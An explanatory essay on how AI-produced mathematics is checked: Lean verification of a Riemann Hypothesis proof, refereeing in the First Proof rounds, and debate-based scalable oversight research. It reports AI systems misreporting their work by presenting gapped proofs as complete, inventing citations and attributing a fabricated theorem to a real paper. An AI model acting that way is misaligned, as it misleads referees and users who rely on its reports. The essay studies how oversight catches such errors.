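The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for any complex number *s* with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, prime numbers follow their expected distribution about as closely as mathematicians could hope.

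Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had made with Claude, the company's model. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of an ordinary paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and the main work took from 6 October to 16 November. One day after the release, the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follows four questions for anyone who claims to have checked a proof in Lean, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

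**Is the formal statement correct?** Alpöge did not write it. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described as part of a larger project on such functions. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then Re(*s*) = 1/2

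Natural numbers in Lean begin at 0, so the second condition removes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third condition is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary one at *s* = 1. A number theorist can compare this line with Riemann's claim in a few minutes. The line was public long before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

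**Does the library compile?** Andrew Sutherland (2026) checked the library at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published his log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without error on the day of the release. He also confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 supporting files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out a doctored version of Mathlib. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported file.

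**Does the library prove that statement?** In 17 million lines, an author could hide a second definition with the same name, or change what a symbol means, so that the final theorem only looked like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, community members wrote a short "challenge" file that used only Mathlib and gave the statement with a placeholder for the proof. Two independent programs compared the challenge with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found that they matched. Sutherland's list of axioms for the main theorems contained only the three standard ones.

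**Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times pointed out in its account of the proof, and a model that searches long enough for a proof might find a bug instead. Programmers have therefore written several kernels independently, in different programming languages. Sutherland's log for 20 November gives these results:

| Checker | What it examined | Result |
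|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The whole exported proof | Accepted it in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof | Accepted it in about three minutes |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

An older version of con-leche did not process the proof because it could not handle one of the definitions. Sutherland recorded this as a missing feature, and the newer version processed the proof without difficulty.

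On 22 November, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана*, Sutherland was still waiting for Lean's own kernel to finish checking the whole exported proof, but the joint statement had already listed that kernel among the checkers used. Someone else may have finished the check sooner, since the communities pooled results from many people. In any case, the kernel had accepted every file separately.

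Agreement among these programs is stronger evidence than agreement among experts who have read the same argument. In Goldman's terms, each program checks the proof in its own way, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean's developers (2026) invite anyone to submit a kernel, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. The kernels share the logical theory behind Lean, however, and a flaw in that theory could cause them all to accept a false proof. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, offer some protection, because their programmers have formally proved that these checkers cannot accept a false proof. That result assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

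Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a product of the company that made the claim also helped to test it. This would be a serious weakness if his log were the only evidence, but he also published the files and commands, and the fastest check takes under four minutes on a large computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). According to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could now be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That seems right about the proof's logic, and the Mathlib definition is short enough to leave little doubt about the statement being proved.

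### What the checks leave open

The programs certified five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another extends it to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians also study wider families to which the proof does not apply.

Nobody has certified that people understand the proof. Alpöge admitted that he was publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that condition (reproduced in Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). His complaint is about what mathematicians owe one another, and the proof could be correct even if he is right. Rubinstein has since circulated a draft explanation of the methods (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證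 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

The kernel's check also doesn't show who found the proof. Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He credits the model with specific ideas, such as how long to make a chain of theta lifts, a technique for moving between different kinds of symmetric functions. These details come from IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere ale matematicii* reports that the Washington Post found it unclear at first how much each had contributed and how much computing they had used. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which went public the same week. That is a reason for caution about his account of the collaboration, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

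A claim that Claude did something no human expert could do would need more evidence. On the same day, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a draft of about 900 pages in which he claims to prove the hypothesis by a different method and without AI. Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, considers it credible, but Masullo says it is unfit for submission. If his proof holds, at least one person answered the question at about the same time as Claude. The certificate would still be valid, but the result would be weaker evidence that the model knows more than the best mathematicians.

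One proof, however difficult, also can't establish how often Claude is right when it believes it has a proof, because the library contains only the argument that worked, not the failed attempts. It is even weaker evidence of how reliable Claude is in medicine or law. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind this proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

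The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had neither accepted nor rejected the proof by 4 December, when Forshaw (2026) wrote *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Its website still described the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete. Even then, the programs cannot supply general acceptance, because it is a form of expert approval.

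### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. These are harder to assess as a group because only some have machine-checked proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the written argument or wait for human referees.

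Even the Lean proofs established less than Alpöge's. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this for the Riemann hypothesis meant checking one line that specialists had written in advance, but for hundreds of problems from most areas of mathematics, somebody has to check each statement and any definitions missing from Mathlib.

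The strongest example in the release is a partial result on the zeta function. The 199-page proof rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region. The statement in the Lean version takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so a mistranslation is unlikely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through the argument, which distinguishes it from other recent AI proofs.

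Another paper claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether a single procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page argument relies on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been independently confirmed by 10 October. A gap in either would leave the conclusion unproven. In a written paper, an author can cite such results without proving them, but a complete Lean proof would have to include proofs of both.

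Within those first four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. In early November, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gave the number of manuscripts as 719, which is 722 minus the three withdrawn. That suggests no further withdrawals in the first month, although the count would not reflect later repairs. A withdrawal means that the claimed result no longer has a proof, while a repair means that it still has one but the published argument was faulty, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

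Seventeen faulty proofs amount to about 2% of the 722 papers, but that figure is a minimum because specialists need far longer than four days to read them all. If a paper without a Lean proof fails, its reasoning probably has a gap, whereas if one with a valid Lean proof fails, it is more likely that the formal statement differs from the problem it was meant to solve. A single count of withdrawals combines these two failures, which need different remedies.

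The release also gives a rough success rate, which the Riemann hypothesis proof does not. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 in the release are around 9% of them. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Solving 9% of a list of major open problems is extraordinary, but someone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know how many of its claimed solutions are wrong, which this rate doesn't show. The company selected what to publish, so the papers may give too favourable a picture of the model's output.

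### Whether the statement says what people meant

A formal proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but only people can decide whether it is the conclusion they wanted. Small differences in convention can change what a formula means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 when 2 and 3 are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who copies a textbook formula without allowing for this may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the original. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them, and Lean's proof checker will correctly accept the proof.

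A problem can also have a loophole before anyone translates it into formal language. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the Clay Institute offers a prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. According to Scientific American, it solves the problem as the institute wrote it, but depends on an external force that pushes the fluid. Many experts had imagined the problem without such a force, and it was unclear whether the method could work without one. Even a perfect formalisation of the official text would have left those experts dissatisfied. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

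Formal checking therefore still needs expert judgement, but it can leave experts with far less to check. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to judge one line instead of 17 million. It saves less work when the statement needs many new definitions. Mathematicians are adding to the available definitions, and the company Axiom Math has used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Someone has to check those definitions too, because a mistake in a definition affects every later proof that uses it.

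Outside mathematics, formal checking works where people can specify exactly what they want. Engineers use it to confirm that chip designs meet their specifications, and French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. In medicine or economics, the important premises are usually observations, such as how many patients recovered. A proof checker can confirm that a recommendation follows from those premises, but not that the patients recovered or that future patients will.

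## What do specialist referees catch, and what do they miss?

Most mathematical arguments have no machine-checked version, so journals send them to referees, specialists who read a proof and decide whether it holds. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems in three rounds during 2026 and relied on referees in the last two. The referees caught false claims and invented citations that a non-specialist could easily have missed. The project's design included no check on the referees' work, so the number of errors they missed is unknown.

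### An informal first round

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They already had the answers but had posted them only in encrypted form, so no model could have learned them in training. Anyone could work on the questions for about a week before they released the answers.

In the organisers' own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think wrote confident proofs for all ten problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two held up under expert review. Gazzetta's *Πέρασε η AI το πιο δύσκολο τεστ μαθηματικών;* reports that one of the two was almost identical to an existing proof. Since the models sounded confident every time, readers could not use their tone to identify the two proofs that held up.

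OpenAI submitted proofs from a model that was still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. Another company statement listed only five, leaving out problem 2. Mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The experts OpenAI consulted had apparently approved a proof that other experts doubted within days, and there was no formal procedure to settle the disagreement.

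Even a correct proof might not have been the model's own work. The rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI admitting that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. The organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Nobody graded the solutions, so developers faced no penalty for submitting a proof that no one could follow.

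### How thirty specialists graded 39 proofs

The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. They chose ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that another specialist had checked. They dropped two candidate problems after preliminary trials turned up published results that made them easy.

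University teams entered three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part without a harness. The four systems produced 39 proofs, one fewer than expected, because errors on OpenAI's servers kept one harness, ProofCouncil, from producing a proof for one problem.

The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, then gave each proof to two or three referees. The referees knew they were reading AI work but not which system had written it, so a developer's reputation could not raise a weak proof's grade. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgements, which the editors then combined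 into one grade per proof.

| Grade | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining complaints are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The organisers counted the top two grades as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decided whether a proof passed. When a proof contained an error or gap, they asked referees to imagine that a competent specialist had repaired it. The proof needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that nobody would have to check the repair, and major revisions otherwise. A proof therefore couldn't pass if it depended on a difficult repair that nobody had made.

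A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. On problem 2, three systems closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, the problem's author, without properly crediting him, and two reused his labels. All three passed, though the organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected at least one of the proofs immediately. A pass in this round therefore means that the mathematics was judged correct, apart from small repairs, but not that the proof credited its sources properly.

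Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, covering seven of the ten problems. Six of the passing proofs came from ProofCouncil, five each from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) harness, and one from Princeton's Momus. Software faults had disrupted Momus's run.

### Where the rejected proofs failed

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. At the crucial step, a system might write that a claim followed from "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the claim.

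Problem 3 is a clear example. It involves several coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find which values of *p* guarantee a probability of at least *p* that the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least *p*. The guarantee fails at *p* = 0.6 because, with two coins of weight 0.5, both must land heads to reach 0.6, which happens only 36% of the time.

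The UCLA harness, which wrote Submission B, correctly showed that the property fails for every *p* above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and it dealt with those two exceptions. For the hard part, the values up to 1/3, the proof relied on two lemmas, or intermediate results, which the system attributed to published papers. Neither lemma seems to appear in those papers, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the first. All three referees recommended rejection. Someone who checked only the steps written out in full could have found nothing wrong.

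ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also based its proof of problem 3 on lemmas that do not appear in the papers it cited for them. The referees recognised that even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would amount to a version of Csóka's conjecture, which nobody has proved. On problem 4, the model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

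ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was harder to see. The argument needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guarantees the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions too rare to affect a probability. The organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this mistake. All three referees rejected the proof.

The referees graded on more than the quality of the writing. On problem 8, they found ChatGPT's proof generally lucid and readable but rejected it because the most crucial step was missing. On problem 7, one referee called the UCLA harness's proof the most poorly written of the four, but it passed because the arguments were correct. These specialists were much better at separating correctness from presentation than the evaluators in the hidden-answer tests, but they also had more time and knew far more about the subject.

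### Disagreements and proofs that were hard to check

Referees sometimes disagreed about a grade. For ProofCouncil's proof of problem 1, one recommended minor revisions and the other graded it essentially flawless. The referees debated longer over whether to reject its proof of problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The system had presented a necessary step as a known fact and supported it with two false citations. The referees thought the step was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but could not question the system about it. They agreed that the proof had a gap but disagreed about how serious it was. All three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT's proof of problem 10, though one placed it between that grade and rejection.

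The editors' summaries describe no proof that one referee judged correct and another judged wrong. This agreement is reassuring, but we can't tell from it how many errors both referees missed. Suppose each referee misses the flaw in 30% of flawed proofs. Two referees will both miss it in 9% of flawed proofs if their oversights are unrelated, but in 30% if they miss the same flaws. For two specialists from one small field, talking in the same room, the rate may well be closer to 30%.

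Some of the accepted proofs were also difficult to verify. A referee of the UCLA harness's proof of problem 6 wrote that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that "it is quite difficult to check line-by-line". ChatGPT's proof of problem 7 was hard to verify because the model never properly stated which method it was using. Both proofs still received the top grade. Referees would be more likely to miss an error in proofs like these than in a well-organised one.

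### What a wrong proof costs

A system bluffs when it presents a proof as complete although the proof probably has a gap. In February, developers could choose which proofs to announce. The organisers removed that option in June by running the systems themselves and publishing every result. But a bluff still carried no greater penalty than an honest failure. On problem 4, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result, while ChatGPT invented a theorem. Both received the grade "reject". OpenAI's prompt had also told ChatGPT not to return until it had achieved a complete proof.

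For the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to withhold an answer rather than give a wrong one. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a withheld answer, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

The effect is easiest to see if every accepted proof scores 1 and every rejected one −1. Let *q* be the probability that the referees accept a proof. The expected score from submitting it is

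*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

This expected score is positive only if *q* is above one half, so a system that expects rejection should withhold its answer. If a rejected proof scored zero, as it effectively did in June, the expected score would be *q*, and submitting an answer could never score worse than withholding it.

However, *q* is the probability that referees accept a proof, not that it is correct. If a proof has a 20% chance of being correct, and referees accept all correct proofs and no wrong ones, submitting it has an expected score of −0.6. If they also accept 40% of wrong proofs, *q* rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the expected score becomes slightly positive. Negative scoring therefore discourages bluffs only to the extent that referees detect them.

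Five systems took part in October. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. A harness called MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, solved none. Every problem had at least one correct solution.

Siege withheld five answers, as the scoring was meant to encourage, and three of the five it submitted were correct. Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, so Siege's submitted answers were no more reliable despite its caution, though five are too few for a firm comparison. The headline results also weaken the incentive to withhold answers, because they count only problems solved. A wrong proof and a withheld one both add nothing to that count, so a developer who cares mainly about the headline still has no reason to withhold answers.

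The October referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains. Good writing therefore can't officially make up for a missing step, which removes another reward for bluffing. Separate scores also reveal weaknesses that a single grade would hide. A third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. The referees considered the citations adequate in seven of its solutions and in only four of Astra's. But the same referees gave all three scores, so a clear style could still have made them more trusting when they judged correctness.

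### Problems that nobody has solved

Specialists had solved every First Proof problem before the systems saw it. A score of nine out of ten therefore shows that a system can solve problems specialists have already solved, which is a much weaker result than being right about problems they haven't solved.

The systems were sometimes much faster than people. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on problem 6 of the June round, and two systems produced essentially flawless proofs within a day. But the time people needed did not reliably predict how well the systems would do. Guth solved problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, and no system made substantial progress on it.

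A few accepted proofs went slightly beyond the human solutions. For problem 3, the human solution established the property only for values of *p* up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 2/*k* for every whole number *k* from 6 upwards, which the referees considered correct and apparently new. Other mathematicians had already settled the even values of *k*, for which 2/*k* is 1 divided by a whole number, and the human solution covers every *k* from 2 × 10^46 upwards. It doesn't cover the odd values below that, so ProofCouncil's result for them is, strictly speaking, a small above-expert claim. The referees had no known answer to compare it with, but they could confirm it because the argument was short and used methods they understood.

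Referees of an unsolved problem would lose other advantages. The June referees had evidently seen the authors' solutions, because some of their comments compare those solutions with the proofs they were refereeing. They also knew the right answer to each problem, so they could recognise at once that Momus was trying to prove false statements on problems 1 and 8. On an open problem, nobody knows the right answer, and specialists may not know which step of a proof will be the hardest.

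Length also makes refereeing difficult. The June rules limited AI solutions to 12 pages, but OpenAI gave one group of specialists a 1,147-page manuscript claiming rigorous constructions of several theories in particle physics. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a critic of OpenAI's claims, the group's work on the pure Yang–Mills part was mainly to check that the formal statements matched the claims made in words. The critic describes the assessments of the other two parts as highly incomplete.

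Refereeing also takes a lot of specialists' time. Thirty people met for two days in June to referee the 39 short proofs. At that rate, the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would take almost 19 such meetings, even if none were longer than 12 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that results may arrive faster than people can review them, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

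A test on unsolved problems does not need referees if it requires formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested systems on 68 conjectures, each to be proved or disproved in Lean with a budget of $300 per problem. The conjectures came from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were open as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and four other systems solved none. The list was fixed in advance, so developers could not report only their successes.

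Astra's 3% is far below the seven out of ten it scored in First Proof, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Bloom chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and a system that found a proof could still fail if it couldn't write the proof in Lean. The gap still suggests that success on recently solved problems is a poor guide to success on unsolved ones.

### Measuring what referees miss

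First Proof could measure its referees' false positive rate by planting known errors. A specialist would take a computer-verified proof and change one difficult step, perhaps by adding a plausible but false lemma or by changing a theorem's "almost everywhere" to "everywhere". The organisers would then mix altered and unaltered verified proofs with the real submissions, and count how often referees miss a planted error and how often they reject a correct proof. They would also need to read the referees' comments, because a referee who accepts an altered proof may have spotted the error and considered it easy to repair.

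Researchers already test AI graders in a similar way. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a model writes a synthetic student solution designed to earn a particular score. A second model compares it with a correct solution and the marking scheme, and returns it for revision if it would earn a different score. The second model also checks that the text reads like one natural attempt, since a clumsy alteration would be too easy to spot. Research proofs have no marking scheme, so specialists would have to confirm that each planted error breaks the argument.

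The number of planted errors limits how much the organisers could conclude. Even if the referees caught all 30, they could still accept almost 10% of wrong proofs, at the usual 95% confidence level. In June, 44% of the 39 proofs passed. By the lower bound from the arithmetic of approval, at least about 37% of the 39 were correct if referees accept at most 10% of wrong proofs, and at least about 19% if they accept up to 30%. ProofCouncil's October result is less sensitive to this rate. Nine of ten proofs were accepted, so the same two rates give bounds of 89% and 86%, although chance matters a great deal with only ten problems.

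Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. Harnesses check their drafts and correct the errors they find, so the errors that remain are likely to be unusually hard to find. The organisers could instead use real mistakes from earlier AI proofs, but they would be limited to mistakes that somebody has already caught.

They could also withhold the authors' solutions from half of the referees. If those referees missed more of the planted errors, the difference would show how much referees rely on already having an answer, which they wouldn't have for an unsolved problem.

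## Does an opponent who attacks the answer help the judge?

First Proof's referees had to find each flaw themselves, and they could not question the system that wrote the proof. If an opponent attacks the answer, the judge only has to recognise the flaws the opponent points out. In most experiments, judges who heard both sides picked the right answer more often than judges who heard a single adviser. But the gains were less dependable when the judge could already see all the evidence. A long argument can also contain an error that neither side can find.

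### Three kinds of opponent

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large software change while a second model, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then objects to a single step, which calls a function from an outside library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can now check which version the system runs without understanding the rest of the program.

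The opponent can be a person. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable model while working on difficult tasks. Those who used the model did much better than the model alone and better than people without its help. But a person questioning a model has to guess where its answer is weak, which is harder the less they know about the subject.

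A second model can ask the questions instead. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model questions the model that made a claim, looks for contradictions, and then rules the claim correct or incorrect.

One of the claims was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, whether Hera had anything to do with marriage, and which other gods did. This time the model named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. These answers cast doubt on the original claim, though Hera and Hymenaeus might both have held the role. The examiner then asked about Hymenaeus, the model confirmed that he was the god of marriage, and the examiner rejected the claim.

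On sets of factual questions, this method caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. If half of a model's claims are false, rates of exactly 70% and 80% would mean that about 73% of the surviving claims are true. The method works because an unsure model tends to give inconsistent answers. But a model with a firm misconception could answer every question consistently and pass.

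In a debate, two equally strong models argue for opposing answers. They take turns making short statements, a person picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way to train models in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the winner of certain board games under perfect play. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from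 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback.

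Their questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, but these judges never saw the story. The debaters and advisers had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, advisers and judges. In other sessions, GPT-4 argued instead of a person. The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, so without help they would have been right about half the time.

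Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. One part of the study used human judges, and the other used language models.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with debate | With one adviser | Without help |
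|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the sessions where a judge with a human adviser chose wrongly, the judge had not got the key evidence from the adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Debate gave no advantage with GPT-4, which repeated old quotations and was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

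Khan and colleagues also found that as arguments became more persuasive, model judges became less accurate when they heard one adviser and more accurate when they heard a debate. Both debaters had become more persuasive, but the one with the right answer had improved more. If that held generally, adding an opponent could make persuasiveness help judges instead of misleading them. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not help them.

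The judges in these experiments lacked facts rather than ability. Anyone who had read the story could probably have answered the questions, and one genuine quotation was sometimes enough to settle the matter. But an expert judging a claim that goes beyond expert knowledge may have all the evidence and still not see which side is reasoning correctly. The result also depends on the quotations being verified. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to notice.

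### Debates in which nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, logic, science and other questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on all nine tasks, and four language models judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues concede that the single adviser is a weak baseline, because it defends the wrong answer half of the time.

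Comparing debate with a judge answering alone is a harder test. Most judges were more accurate with debate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On written questions with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate when the debaters were copies of itself.

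Kenton and colleagues then looked only at cases where the adviser would have chosen the answer it defended. This is closer to ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person usually questions one model about its own answer. The adviser was right on 84% of the written questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent lowered the false positive rate in the approval formula a lot, because judges caught many more of the wrong answers, and lowered the true positive rate a little, because they also rejected a few more of the right ones.

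### Judges who already have an opinion

An expert who hears an above-expert claim usually already has an opinion about it, whereas the judges of the hidden stories had none. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing GPT-4o argue from scientific sources, either in a debate or as a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). After the sessions, people with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate with debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

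In the sessions with one adviser, judges who started out wrong changed sides 74.7% of the time when the model advising them was right, but judges who started out right still changed sides 50.7% of the time when the model was wrong. By Goldman's calculation, a judge's change of mind multiplies the odds that the adviser is right by only about 1.5.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser. The debate group started lower, which may explain part of its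 gain, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that voted after reading a debate, with confident members' votes counting more, reached 65.3%.

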